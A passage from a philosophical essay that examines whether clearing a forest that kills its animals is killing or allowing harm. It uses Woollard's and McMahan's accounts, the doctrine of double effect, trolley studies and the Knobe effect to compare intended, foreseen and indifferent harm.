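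Other philosophers put these cases in a category of their own, which Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call enabling harm. They think an agent should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. On this view, the managers would have to spend more to avoid crushing a hundred squirrels than to avoid starving a hundred, even though starving is probably the worse way to die.

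### Who provided the support

According to the remaining approach, some of these cases are killings and others are not. McMahan defended a version of it in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). As the Stanford entry summarises his view, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either still needs his contribution or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, he does the harm. For example, a firefighter who sets up a net under a falling person and then moves it to catch five others lets that person die, while an enemy who takes the net away kills him.

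By this test, the managers killed the animals that starved. The company did not provide the forest, which had long fed animals without the company's help. By contrast, a villager who has put out hay for deer every winter and then stops lets the deer die rather than killing them, because she provided the food and would have to make more effort to keep providing it. She may still have behaved badly, but she needs less justification than the managers do.

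Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, agrees with much of this but thinks it matters most whose resources form the barrier. In her main example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car is in its path. Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he reaches a hospital, drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. On her view, Bob merely allowed Victor to die if the car was Bob's, but did the harm if it was Victor's, although his movements were the same in both cases.

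Woollard brings ownership into the distinction because she thinks the doctrine of doing and allowing exists to protect what is ours. My body would not be mine if others were allowed to damage it whenever they needed to, or if I had to use it to help them whenever that would do more good. A rule against doing harm prevents the first, and a permission to allow harm prevents the second. So we have to know what belongs to whom before we can say whether an agent has intruded on a victim.

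Woollard and McMahan would disagree about a plantation. Suppose the company planted the trees forty years ago and squirrels moved in. The trees now grow without help and the squirrels already live on them, so felling them fails McMahan's conditions for allowing harm, and on his view the company kills the squirrels that starve. Woollard considers a donor whose bank account has been sending its interest to a poor village for more than a year without any effort from him. She thinks he merely allows harm if he takes the money back, because it is still his, though he may have to give the villagers appropriate notice. If the plantation belongs to the company in the same way, the company merely allows the squirrels to starve. It still kills any squirrels its machines crush, since owning a car doesn't entitle someone to run a person over with it.

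In the original forest, the managers hold legal title to the land. But Woollard's "belonging" is a moral notion that requires less than legal ownership. For these purposes, a rented car belongs to the person renting it, even though she can't sell it. In a note, Woollard adds that a victim's resources include natural resources that nobody had previously claimed and that the victim is obviously using. A squirrel is obviously using its tree. However, she also says that removing a naturally occurring barrier does not impose on the victim, and so does not come under the strong constraint against doing harm. Presumably she means something like a rock that happens to lie between a person and a landslide, not a place where somebody lives, but she doesn't say so.

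We can reach the same conclusion without relying on ownership. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reviews Woollard's later book, which includes a case where Smith sucks all the oxygen out of Jones's house and Jones dies. Smith surely does harm, and Woollard explains this by saying that the absence of oxygen is contrary to our normal presuppositions. We could say the same about the sudden absence of trees from a forest.

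Blair objects that this makes killing depend on what people have come to expect. In a war where bombs regularly use up the oxygen around them, people expect suffocation, but someone who drops such a bomb still kills people. The objection is especially strong for land clearing. If expectations determined what counts as killing, clearing would become less like killing as it became more common, and a company working in a region where nearly all the forest had already gone could say that it merely allowed the last animals to die. McMahan's test avoids this result, and I think it supports the better verdict on the original forest, that the managers killed the animals that starved as well as those the machines crushed.

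### From killing to an intended wrong

Calling the deaths killings does not make them intended. But if the forest belonged to the animals, there may be something else that the managers did intend and that wronged them. The argument goes like this:

1. The animals have some claim to the places they live on.
2. Taking what another has a claim to, without consent, wrongs them in itself, whatever happens afterwards.
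3. The managers intend to take the forest, because they can't grow the crops without the land.
4. So the managers intend something that wrongs the animals, even though they don't intend the deaths.

Premise 3 seems safe if the other two premises are true. A manager might object that she intends only to use the land, and that its belonging to animals is an unfortunate fact about it. But a thief who wants something warm, and would have been happier to find a coat that nobody owned, could say the same about the coat he takes. We still say that he stole it on purpose, because he set out to take that coat, and taking it is what wrongs the owner.

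### Whether animals have a claim to where they live

John Hadley has argued that wild animals should have property rights in their habitat, with human guardians to represent them when a landholder wants to change it. He bases this largely on the animals' need for the places they live in. Josh Milburn has explored a different basis, the idea associated with John Locke that people come to own things by working on them. A beaver that builds a dam or a bird that builds a nest has arguably done this.

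Whether the animals' claim to the forest rests on need or labour matters a lot in deciding whether the managers did harm. Woollard holds that a resource belongs to someone through a relationship that does not depend on need. In her book, as Blair reports it, a barrier that the victim doesn't own can count as the victim's only if the victim has a "non-need based claim" to it or a third party has authorised its use. Otherwise, a starving person could say that your lunch was his, and that you harmed him by eating it. So on her account, even an urgent need for the forest doesn't make it the animals' own. Labour would be the right sort of claim, and long use might be. But labour covers only part of the forest, since animals such as deer graze on what grows there and build nothing.

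Long use is the more promising basis for saying that the land was the animals' own. It also fits a distinction many people would probably accept between the forest and a wheat field. Mice use the field too, but the farmer was there first and they moved in because of what he planted, whereas the company came to the forest after the animals. Still, most wheat fields were once something else, and if the first users kept their claims after the land was first ploughed, much of the world's farmland would belong partly to animals that no longer exist.

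Woollard takes the core of belonging to include a right to exclusive control, but wild animals have exclusive control of very little. A single oak may feed squirrels, jays and deer, and none of them has a duty to leave acorns for the others. A defender could reply that people who share a common pasture also lack exclusive control against each other, but an outsider who fences it off wrongs all of them. This reply seems right to me, but the commoners can make rules among themselves, which squirrels and jays cannot.

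Others also need an owner's consent to use or buy her property, and an animal can't give it. Hadley's guardians are meant to decide for the animal, as guardians do for young children who inherit property. The proposal would work only if the guardians could sometimes agree to let the land be cleared, since an owner who could never consent would have a stronger veto than any human landowner.

Timothy Hall's view of these cases raises a more basic difficulty. He treats the removal of things people need as a "denial of resources", and he thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. He also thinks the constraints on such denials, unlike the constraint on ordinary killing, do not come from the personal rights people have before any political arrangements exist. If so, we can't say the company ignored the squirrels' claim without first showing that a fair system of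 property would give them a share. Hadley can be read as arguing for such a system, but then his proposal is about what the law should become, and it is harder to accuse the managers of stealing under rules that nobody has adopted.

Some people will think that only persons can own things. Woollard discusses this worry using the example of a rare tree. The tree's destruction is bad, which gives us a reason not to destroy it, and destroying it is usually wrong even to avoid some personal sacrifice. But we have authority over our own bodies and resources, so we may often refuse to save the tree when that would require a sacrifice. Doing harm can therefore be harder to justify than allowing it even where the victim owns nothing. Trees still differ from persons, because we may destroy one rare tree to save several but may not kill one person to save several others. If animals are like trees in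 this respect, the managers need a good reason to kill them, but they have not taken the animals' property, and the argument for an intended wrong fails at premise 1.

### Whether taking land uses its owners

Suppose the animals do have a claim. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong has defended a principle that would support premise 2. On his view, using people as a means is wrong because their bodies and property belong to them, and others may not use either for their own purposes without consent, unless the owner has a duty to allow it. Quong was writing about people, but we can ask what his principle would imply for the forest.

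The company uses the land to grow crops. If the land belongs to the animals, the company is using their property without their consent. It makes no difference that the managers would have been just as happy with an empty forest, because a car thief doesn't need the car to have an owner either. Quong's principle and Quinn's classification treat the company differently. Quinn asks whether the agent's plan involves the victim, and the company's plan does not involve the squirrels. Under Quong's principle, the company is like the hunter, because the hunter takes an animal's body, the company takes the place where it lives, and both use what belongs to the animal for their own ends.

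The principle also separates cases that look very similar from the animals' side. If smoke from a smelter kills the forest next door, the animals there lose their habitat as completely as if the smelter's owners had taken the land, but the owners make no use of it. They damage the animals' property as a side effect of what they do on their own land. So even if we grant the animals a claim to the land, only some displacement counts as using what is theirs.

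It is less clear how much the intended wrong should affect our view of the deaths. Woollard thinks a person's authority over her body is much more important than her authority over other resources, and harder to override. Taking a home is therefore a lesser wrong than taking a life, other things being equal. The earlier case of Jack, whose lie sent Sam to the coffeehouse, also suggested that a small intended wrong does not turn a resulting death into something like terror bombing.

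Jack had no idea that Sam would die, but the managers know what will happen. They are more like someone who steals a coat from a stranger in a snowstorm, knowing that she will freeze. The thief has killed her, whereas a man who refused to lend her his own coat would have let her die. But the thief would be glad to hear that she had found shelter, so her death is still a side effect of the theft. The problem of closeness arises again here, because it is unclear whether he intends her to be without a coat or intends only to have it himself. If he does intend her to be without it, McMahan's revised definition makes the theft direct agency, since he believes that losing the coat is enough to kill her. The managers' case would then depend on whether they intend the animals to be without the forest, and I doubt that we understand that question well enough to rest much on the answer.

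Premise 2 is easier to test. Suppose the company could move every animal, without stress or injury, to an empty forest that was just as good. People whom a government drives off their land have a serious complaint even if it resettles them somewhere equally comfortable, because the land was theirs and nobody asked them. It is hard to see what complaint the squirrels would have. They would have food, shelter and other squirrels, and they have no idea of the old forest as their property. If they would have no complaint, then taking the forest wrongs them only because of what it does to their lives, and premise 2 is false of them. It might still be true of animals that would go on missing a particular place in surroundings that were just as good, if there are any such animals.

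## Whether intending a death makes the killing harder to justify

If taking the forest wrongs the animals only because they die, the managers can say that they didn't need any of the animals to die. This helps them only if a killing is easier to justify when the killer does not intend it. Most people feel that way about the two bombers, but we still need a reason why intention should matter. Thomas Nagel and Quinn both tried to give one by looking at how someone who kills on purpose has to think.

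### Guided by evil

In one of Nagel's examples, a driver has crashed on a lonely road at night and his passengers are badly hurt. The only car nearby belongs to an old woman who has panicked and locked herself in her bathroom. He could make her tell him where the keys are by twisting her small grandchild's arm. Most of us would hesitate, although a sore arm matters much less than the passengers' lives. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, explained the hesitation roughly as follows:

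1. Someone who aims at an evil, even as a means, lets the evil guide what he does. If he has produced too little of it, he has to produce more.
2. Evil is by its nature something that ought to repel us.
3. So someone who aims at an evil is heading in exactly the direction that its badness gives him reason to avoid.

Nagel called this "swimming head-on against the normative current". If the child doesn't cry out, the driver has to twist harder. If the hunter's first shot only wounds the deer, he has to follow it and shoot again. The managers don't have to pursue the animals' deaths in this way. If half the animals left the forest the night before, the machines would take the same route in the morning and nobody would go after the ones that escaped. The managers aren't guided by the deaths, so they don't commit the fault Nagel describes. But on his argument, the death of a victim who plays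 no part in the plan counts only as one bad result to weigh against the good ones.

Bennett thought the argument gets its force from a different kind of case, in which someone wants evil for its own sake. The terror bomber wants a surrender and would gladly have it without the deaths. Steinhoff (2018) counts this as a refutation in *Wild Goose Chase*, a critical survey of attempts to justify double effect. Bennett also pointed out that the tactical bomber "relentlessly and ingeniously pursues" a path that is bound to kill. For example, if the wind carries him towards empty fields, he turns back towards the factory and the hospital beside it.

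Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, sides with Nagel. She argues that every means is itself a nearer end, so the terror bomber is pursuing the deaths. The tactical bomber will choose an hour when few people are about and use his most accurate bomb, which shows that he is not pursuing them. This establishes that the two men deliberate differently. Bennett never denied that, since his own test separates them, but he did deny that the difference matters morally. Nagel gives less support for its moral importance than the image of the current suggests. According to Moschella, he thought the difference was important to how the act appears to the person doing it, but that there was no decisive answer to whether it was important morally.

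Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), also doubted that anyone had found a good reason to treat intended harm as special. If evil ought to repel us, it ought to repel anyone who foresees it, and the managers foresee it at least as clearly as the hunter does. A defender of Nagel can answer that the managers may count each death as a reason against clearing, and think that the crops outweigh it, while the hunter counts the deer's death as something to bring about. But the hunter can also think that the death is bad for the deer and that his family's hunger outweighs it. The only remaining difference is that his plan requires the death, which we already knew before Nagel's argument.

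Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, whom Steinhoff follows here, see another problem with the word "evil". If it means something wrong, then Nagel is explaining why an act is wrong by saying that it aims at a wrong, which is circular. If it means something bad for someone, then aiming at it is not always wrong, since we may aim to hurt a person who is wrongfully attacking others. Nagel's defenders could limit the claim to victims who have done nothing to bring the harm on themselves, which would still cover civilians and deer. They would then have to explain why innocence matters so much more when we aim at a harm than when we only foresee it, and the idea of being guided by evil no longer helps explain that.

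### Treated as available

Quinn looked at what the killer has to presume about the victim. His argument has four steps:

1. Someone who knowingly causes a death in pursuit of a goal presumes that the victim's life matters less than the goal.
2. Someone who involves the victim because this serves the goal also presumes that the victim may be given a role in serving it.
3. That additional presumption is offensive in itself, because it treats the victims "as if they were then and there for his purposes".
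4. So killings that involve both presumptions are harder to justify than killings that involve only the presumption about what the victim's life is worth.

The managers presume only that the animals' lives matter less than the crops. Quinn called this presumption morally questionable, and he recognised that people also have a strong right not to be sacrificed as side effects. His account therefore gives a complaint to victims who play no part in the plan, and an additional one to those who do.

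In Steinhoff's main counterexample, a villain telephones you and credibly threatens to kill ten children unless you immediately slap the innocent man standing next to you, and you do it. You have used him, but you needn't think that he exists for your purposes or for the children's. You can believe that he has a right not to be slapped, that saving ten lives overrides it, and that you owe him an apology. In another version, the villain demands only a slapping movement, and the man's face happens to be in the way. Steinhoff finds no difference between your attitudes in the two versions.

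Saving ten lives would justify a slap whether it was a means or a side effect, so this example is a poor test of the difference. Quinn claimed only that using someone takes a stronger justification. To test that, we would need a threat so slight that it barely justifies hitting the man as a side effect, and then ask whether it also justifies hitting him as a means. Steinhoff's other example is harder for Quinn to answer. When you ask a stranger the time, you use him for your purposes without wronging him. This seems to imply that using someone is objectionable only when it harms him, and then we need to know what the use adds to the harm.

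Steinhoff also turns Quinn's counting of presumptions against him. People commonly think it bad to die in vain. The slap that saved the children at least served a purpose, while the man who happened to be in the way suffered for nothing, and whoever hit him presumed it was permissible to harm someone to no purpose. Hunters sometimes defend themselves in a similar way by saying that they waste nothing, whereas the carcasses under the company's machines are wasted. Quinn could reply that being useful is no comfort to a victim who never agreed to it. Counting presumptions can't settle the dispute, because it depends on which presumption is worse.

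Quinn imagined that the civilians had good bomb shelters, to show that only the terror bomber gives his victims a role. The terror bomber could then succeed only if they cooperated by staying outside, while the tactical bomber would see no point in that. Steinhoff answers that if the civilians had anti-aircraft guns, the tactical bomber would need their cooperation too, since they would have to hold their fire. That is true, but the tactical bomber would need them only not to stop him, and he would do just as well if the city were empty.

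The philosopher Victor Tadros tried to base the rule against using people on each person's right to set her own ends. On his view, someone who harms you for his own goal makes you serve an end you have not chosen, and he may do that only if you consent or already have a duty to serve it. Steinhoff objects that the tactical bomber's victims also had ends of their own, such as staying alive, and that the dead can no longer set any. If Tadros replies that only the terror bomber makes people *serve* an end, he restates the rule without explaining it.

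Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can do permissible things for exactly the reasons Quinn finds offensive. A manager could vote for a clearing that the company badly needs while regarding the animals as material for human use. If Quinn's explanation were right, this attitude would make his vote wrong, and the doctrine could no longer explain why acts like the clearing are permissible.

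Step 3 therefore seems to be a moral conviction with little argument to support it. Every moral argument rests on some premise it doesn't defend, so this isn't a fault in itself, but people who don't share the conviction have been given no reason to adopt it.

### The pilot who asks for advice

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. It would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend. He wants to know how much the factory matters and how many children are in the hospital, and he can find out both by looking at the target. The managers deciding whether to clear the forest are in the same position. They should ask what lives there and who needs the crops, and they can't learn either by examining their own intentions.

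T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). We can use a moral principle to decide what to do or to criticise how somebody else decided. Suppose someone promises to sell you his house, then breaks the promise because another buyer offers more. Scanlon thinks this is wrong because the seller promised. He thinks the seller's selfishness is a fault in how he decided, and that it is a mistake to say it made the act wrong. He believes people make the same mistake about the bombers when they take a fault in the terror bomber's reasoning for what makes the raid impermissible.

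In Scanlon's view, the raid is impermissible because it violates a principle about war. Attackers may use deadly force only if they can expect a military advantage from it, such as destroying weapons. The expected harm to noncombatants must also be proportional to that advantage and no greater than necessary to gain it. If there is no factory and the bombs would only kill civilians, attackers may not drop them, whatever they intend.

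Moschella answers that this begs the question. Frightening a government into surrender might end a war sooner than destroying a factory would, so Scanlon must explain why it doesn't count as a military advantage. Unless he can do that without appealing to intention, the principle looks designed to fit the verdicts. Scanlon said he only wanted to show that such principles need not make permissibility depend on intent, and he has shown that. But Moschella is right that he has not justified the principle, and he can't object that the doctrine of double effect lacks a foundation while relying on a principle that also lacks one.

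She herself grounds the doctrine in natural law, the tradition in which it developed. In the version she follows, certain goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, are basic to human flourishing, and no one may intentionally damage one of them, even for the sake of another. She gives three reasons for limiting this ban to intended damage. What we choose shapes our character in a way that what we only accept does not. We fully control our choices but not their effects. And nobody could obey a ban on all damage to these goods, because every choice neglects some of them, as when she stays home to finish a paper and her friends feel snubbed.

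The third reason is the most persuasive because it explains why an absolute ban must have a limit, and intention is an obvious place to set it. This reason gives much less support to the secular version of the doctrine, which bans nothing absolutely, because people can obey a rule of weighing harms, whichever harms it covers. Moschella herself says that the doctrine depends on a theory with absolute prohibitions of this kind. The basic goods in her theory are also human goods, so the ban doesn't cover the hunter's deer.

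Moschella offers two cases that differ only in intention. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, a local politician whose policies you think are harmful. In the first case, you divert it only to save the five. In the second, you also want to end the policies by killing her. Moschella thinks the diversion is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and she suggests that anyone who disagrees should imagine explaining it honestly to the politician's widower.

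The widower would certainly care, but Scanlon can say that the widower cares about what the act meant, which depends on the reasons behind it even when its permissibility does not. Moschella's verdict is also hard to accept because it implies that a bystander set on the politician's death must let the five die, although anyone else at the switch would be allowed to save them. Moschella could reply that the bystander should divert the trolley and drop the murderous part of his plan. That is good advice about his character, but Thomson would give him the same advice about the switch.

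McMahan's examples support the view that intention matters. A nephew who sends his rich uncle out into a storm acts innocently if he merely ignores a tiny risk of lightning, but McMahan thinks that hoping for the lightning transforms the morality of the act. He also describes an accident victim who will die within a day unless a passer-by gives first aid in the next five minutes, at a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. She may refuse because of the risk. In McMahan's case, though, the risk doesn't bother her, and she leaves the victim to die because he carries a donor card and two of her friends need organs.

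Quinn has no special objection to the passer-by either, since the victim had no right to her help. Nelkin and Rickless, in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), accept Quinn's distinction but argue for an independent right that would apply even here. Scanlon could say that she was free to leave but did so for an appalling reason, which describes the case as well as their account does. We can see that something has gone badly wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the act or in the passer-by.

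Some defenders concede Thomson's point and drop the agent's state of mind from the doctrine. In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Howard Nye agrees with critics that our moral reasons cannot depend on our intentions in this way. He proposes that benefits give us weaker reasons to act when we secure them by means of harm to others, whatever we intend. In *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, Frugé (2019) starts from a similar objection and appeals to the intentions that someone could have in doing the act.

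Under a doctrine like Nye's, the pilot can answer his question by looking at the target and finding out whether the gain would come from the ruined factory or from the dead children. In McMahan's pair of bombings, a single blast destroys the factory and kills the children, so either pilot may go ahead if losing the factory is enough to justify the raid. The doctrine therefore loses the contrast between the pilots, which defenders regard as their best evidence. In practice this loss is rather small, because people who bomb cities to spread terror seldom have a sufficient military reason that they aren't acting on. The doctrine also still distinguishes the hunter from the managers, because the hunter gets venison by killing deer, whereas the crops don't come from the squirrels' deaths. But Nye still has to answer a version of Bennett's question and explain why a benefit should count for less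 when a death produces it than when a death accompanies it.

### What the trolley cases explain

Most of the standard test cases descend from Foot's tram, which later writers turned into a trolley. In the best-known variation, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Many people who would divert the trolley onto one person would not push the man, although one dies and five live either way. The doctrine of double effect fits both judgments. Pushing the man saves the five only because his body stops the trolley. The man on the side track is in the same position as the animals in the forest, because the five would be safe even if he weren't there.

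Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the doctrine only removes an objection to diverting the trolley. In Foot's hospital case, the numbers are the same and the death is again a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong, so something other than intention separates the two cases.

Thomson's loop case, from *The Trolley Problem* (1985), raises a different problem. The side track now curves back to the five, so the trolley would kill them from the other direction if the man's body didn't stop it. The bystander therefore needs the man to be there, as in the footbridge case. Thomson thought diverting the trolley was still permissible, since a little extra track could not make so great a moral difference. If so, the push must be wrong for some reason other than that it uses a person. Defenders can say that diverting is wrong in the loop case. Or they can follow Kamm, who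 suggests that the bystander may act *because* the man will be hit without acting *in order* to hit him, though this is a fine distinction to justify a killing with.

Moschella explains the footbridge case without double effect. On her narrow view of intention, someone who pushes the man does not intend his death, because the plan requires only that his body block the trolley. She says pushing him is wrong because it is unfair to force this on him. That seems reasonable for the footbridge, but it leaves her account of the bombers open to Bennett's point that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead.

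By 2008 Thomson had changed her mind about the simple case as well. In *Turning the Trolley* she argued that a bystander who would not sacrifice himself to save the five may not sacrifice someone else to save them. She thought that people approve of diverting the trolley because they haven't reflected enough. If she is right, neither killing in the famous pair of cases is permissible, so the doctrine has no difference between them to explain. Her argument also creates a difficulty for the managers, who would presumably not clear the forest if their own families had to starve for it.

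### How people judge

Hauser, Cushman, Young and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put trolley cases to about 5,000 people online, including two versions of the loop. In one, a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley. In the other, a heavy object would stop it, and a man was standing in front of the object. Diverting the trolley kills one man in both versions, but 56% of people allowed it when the man would stop the trolley, and 72% when the object would. Most could not give a principle that would explain their answers. This looks like good evidence that people respond to the difference between a means and a side effect without having learned a doctrine about it.

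Feltz and May (2017) pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*. People judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, by 0.87 standard deviations in studies that compared separate groups and by 0.57 in studies where the same people judged both. The size of the gap depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact, such as by pushing.

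Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, found the same ordering across their sample. Average approval by country for sacrificing the one was 81% in the simple trolley case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. Approval fell nine points when the rescue needed the victim, and another 21 when it meant pushing him off a bridge. Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested 27,502 people in 45 countries. People everywhere objected more when the agent used personal force. Force and intention clearly reinforced each other in Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern ones was inconclusive.

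Neither a hunter with a rifle nor a bulldozer driver pushes anyone. So the loop case is a better guide than the footbridge case to how people would compare the hunter with the managers, and it produces the smaller gap. These studies also used human victims, and people may judge the killing of animals differently.

How much this proves is disputed. In *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2016), Cushman accepts that people consistently judge in line with the doctrine. But most psychological theories trace this pattern to an accidental by-product of how the mind works, and he thinks this may give us some reason to question its moral significance. People are also readier to call a harm intentional when they already disapprove of it, an effect associated with the philosopher Joshua Knobe. So they may sometimes condemn an act before they classify the harm as intentional,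 even though the classification is supposed to explain the condemnation.

Steinhoff suspects that people judge the cases in the standard examples differently because the cases differ in more than intention. In his own pair of cases, a private person with a just cause throws a grenade at a mark in front of a pedestrian, in one case intending the pedestrian's death and in the other only foreseeing it. Steinhoff thinks the two acts are equally justified. Moschella disagrees, but she also thinks the example is a bad test, because we don't know what the cause is or why the thrower couldn't first warn the pedestrian. She doesn't rest her own defence on intuitions, which she thinks depend on feelings that bias and mistaken beliefs can shape.

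Still, the intuitions matter. Quinn's third step has little other support, and if people in most of the world did not share the conviction, there would be hardly any reason to believe it. Their agreement supports it only weakly, because people have agreed just as widely on things that were false. The critics can also explain the agreement without assuming the doctrine is true. People are good at noticing what kind of person they are dealing with, and they may mistake a fault in the agent for a fault in the act.

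### If the critics are right

Suppose that intention never affects whether an act is permissible, even in Nye's indirect way. Then if the hunt and the clearing kill the same animals and feed the same people, and neither the hunter nor the managers could have fed those people with less harm, either both are permissible or neither is. The managers would need at least as great a benefit as the hunter to justify the deaths, and people would lose much of the comfort they take in not having intended to kill.

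Scanlon allows that intentions still help us predict what someone will do next. The rancher who flattened the scrub to get rid of the wild dogs will probably go after any that survive, whereas the company has no reason to chase animals that leave and stay away. Intentions also affect blame, as with the manager who voted for a justified clearing because he liked the thought of the animals dying.

But someone who kills as a side effect may be just as much to blame as someone who kills on purpose. Steinhoff discusses two arsonists compared by the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch. Alan takes money to burn down a house, knowing for certain that a man inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill the man, and does it by burning down the house. Both regret the death but care more about the money. Sarch thinks Bobby is more culpable, while Steinhoff thinks they are equally culpable. Moschella defends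 the doctrine but agrees with Steinhoff, because it excuses a side effect only when the agent has a proportionate reason for accepting it, and Alan has none. If they are right, managers who clear a forest for a little extra profit are no less to blame than someone who takes the same money to kill the animals in it.

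## Killing from indifference compared with killing from ill will

Sarch's two arsonists at least regretted the death they caused. The managers who clear the forest may not regret anything and, if challenged, would probably say they had nothing against the animals. Having nothing against the animals is different from not intending their deaths. The hunter intends to kill the deer but bears it no ill will. The manager who voted for the clearing because he liked the thought of the animals dying does bear them ill will, although the plan doesn't require their deaths. Blame may depend more on such attitudes than on what the plan required.

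### What resentment responds to

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, argued that our practice of holding people responsible does not depend on whether determinism is true. He began with how much other people's attitudes towards us matter to us. If someone accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of malice or contempt for your existence. But you will resent the malice or contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident.

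Strawson grouped malice with contemptuous disregard and did not rank them. He thought resentment is a reaction to the quality of another person's will, and rests on a demand for some degree of goodwill, or at least for the absence of "active ill will or indifferent disregard". A manager who says she bore the animals no ill will has addressed only half of that minimum, since she may still have disregarded them.

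He also discussed the pleas that make resentment inappropriate, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" and "it was the only way". They show that the agent could have caused the injury and still had the attitude that the victim was entitled to demand. But the manager who says "I didn't care either way" admits that she lacked that attitude, which is the fault she is trying to excuse.

Some people are exempt from such demands. Strawson thought that we tend to suspend resentment towards young children and people who wholly lack a moral sense, and to think instead about how to manage or treat them. This exemption doesn't cover a manager who cares about her staff and her dog, because she is capable of concern but doesn't extend it to squirrels.

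Squirrels presumably don't resent anything, but other people can be indignant for them. Strawson described indignation as resentment on another's behalf, and he took the demand for regard behind it to cover "all men", adding "as we now think". He was reporting where people then drew the line, and he gave no argument for drawing it there. Someone who already believes that killing an animal needs a justification has good reason to extend the demand to animals. For someone who believes we owe animals no regard, indifference to squirrels is not a fault.

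### Three managers

Managers who bear no ill will can still differ a great deal. Suppose three companies clear similar forests to grow the same crop. The reluctant manager thinks the deaths are bad, so she pays for a survey, waits until the young birds have left their nests, and gives up some land to keep a strip of trees along the stream. The indifferent manager reads a survey with the same findings, then sends in the machines on the cheapest date. The incurious manager never asks what lives there.

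The doctrine of double effect suits the reluctant manager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as guidance on how far people may go in pursuing something good, and adds that we can reasonably assume agents who regret a harm will try to avoid or reduce it. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some additional risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. His requirement helps test regret, because a manager who says she is sorry but won't delay the machines by a week is hard to tell apart from the indifferent one. Regret alone doesn't excuse the harm. Strawson's plea for someone who causes an injury reluctantly applies only if her reasons acceptably override her reluctance, and a small extra profit would not be a good enough reason.

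The indifferent manager might meet all four of Mangan's conditions. She intends the crops and not the deaths, the deaths don't produce the crops, and the crops may be important enough. But she would have gone ahead for something trivial, so she meets the proportionality condition only by luck. She will meet the requirement to look for less harmful methods only if the least harmful method is also the cheapest. If she happens to meet both, Scanlon could say that the clearing is permissible and that the fault lies in how she decided to do it. The only condition she can be sure of meeting is that she doesn't intend the deaths. People who think this condition is the whole doctrine will excuse her, though she has done none of the weighing the doctrine requires.

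The incurious manager can say that she didn't know. That was a good excuse for the managers who relied on a mistaken survey, because they had tried to find out. She didn't try, and everybody knows that animals live in forests. If she would have waited for the nests to empty had she known about them, she was careless, and she will probably be upset when she learns what happened. If she would have gone ahead anyway, she is as indifferent as the manager who read the survey and ignored it, though she had no survey to read. Her excuse is better if nobody in her trade has ever asked, since her failure to ask then tells us less about her.

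Some people avoid asking because they suspect the answer. A manager who cancels the survey so she won't have to act on it seems worse than a careless one, since she goes out of her way not to know. But she also shows that the deaths would have mattered to her, while the indifferent manager gives no sign of this.

### The chairman who did not care

Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) tested how people judge an indifferent agent. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits. In one story, he adds that it will harm the environment, and in the other, that it will help. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted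 effect. Knobe then asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had caused it intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who orders his squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, the average rating was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

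In both stories, the chairman has the same attitude as the indifferent manager. The low rating for praise fits Strawson's claim that we don't feel gratitude for a benefit that is only a by-product of somebody's plan for something else. If people expect us to care about the environment, the chairman falls short in both stories, so he gets blame for the harm and no credit for the help.

Later studies mostly found the same pattern. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, both successful. In one of them, the large Many Labs 2 project, the gap between responses to the two stories was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. The most informative replication is *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people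 in Germany. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% said it was intentional, while only 7.5% of those who read about the help said the same. Average blame was 5.18 and average praise 2.44, on a scale from 1 to 6.

About a tenth of the Germans who read about the harm denied that it was intentional. They still gave the chairman an average of 3.70 for blame, slightly above the middle of the scale, while those who called the harm intentional gave him 5.34. So people who accept the defence "he didn't mean to" blame him less, but they still blame him a good deal. Respondents in managerial jobs were about 5 percentage points more likely than other people to call the harm intentional, although Schmidt-Petri and colleagues describe these comparisons between groups as exploratory.

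In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 416 Iranian university students 16 different scenarios, with 26 students reading each, and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. The groups were small, but a gap as large as Knobe's should be easy to see with 26 people on each side, so the explanation more likely lies in the scenarios, the wording or the population. In Germany, too, the gap was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, so the size of the effect may depend partly on where people grew up.

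### What the answers mean

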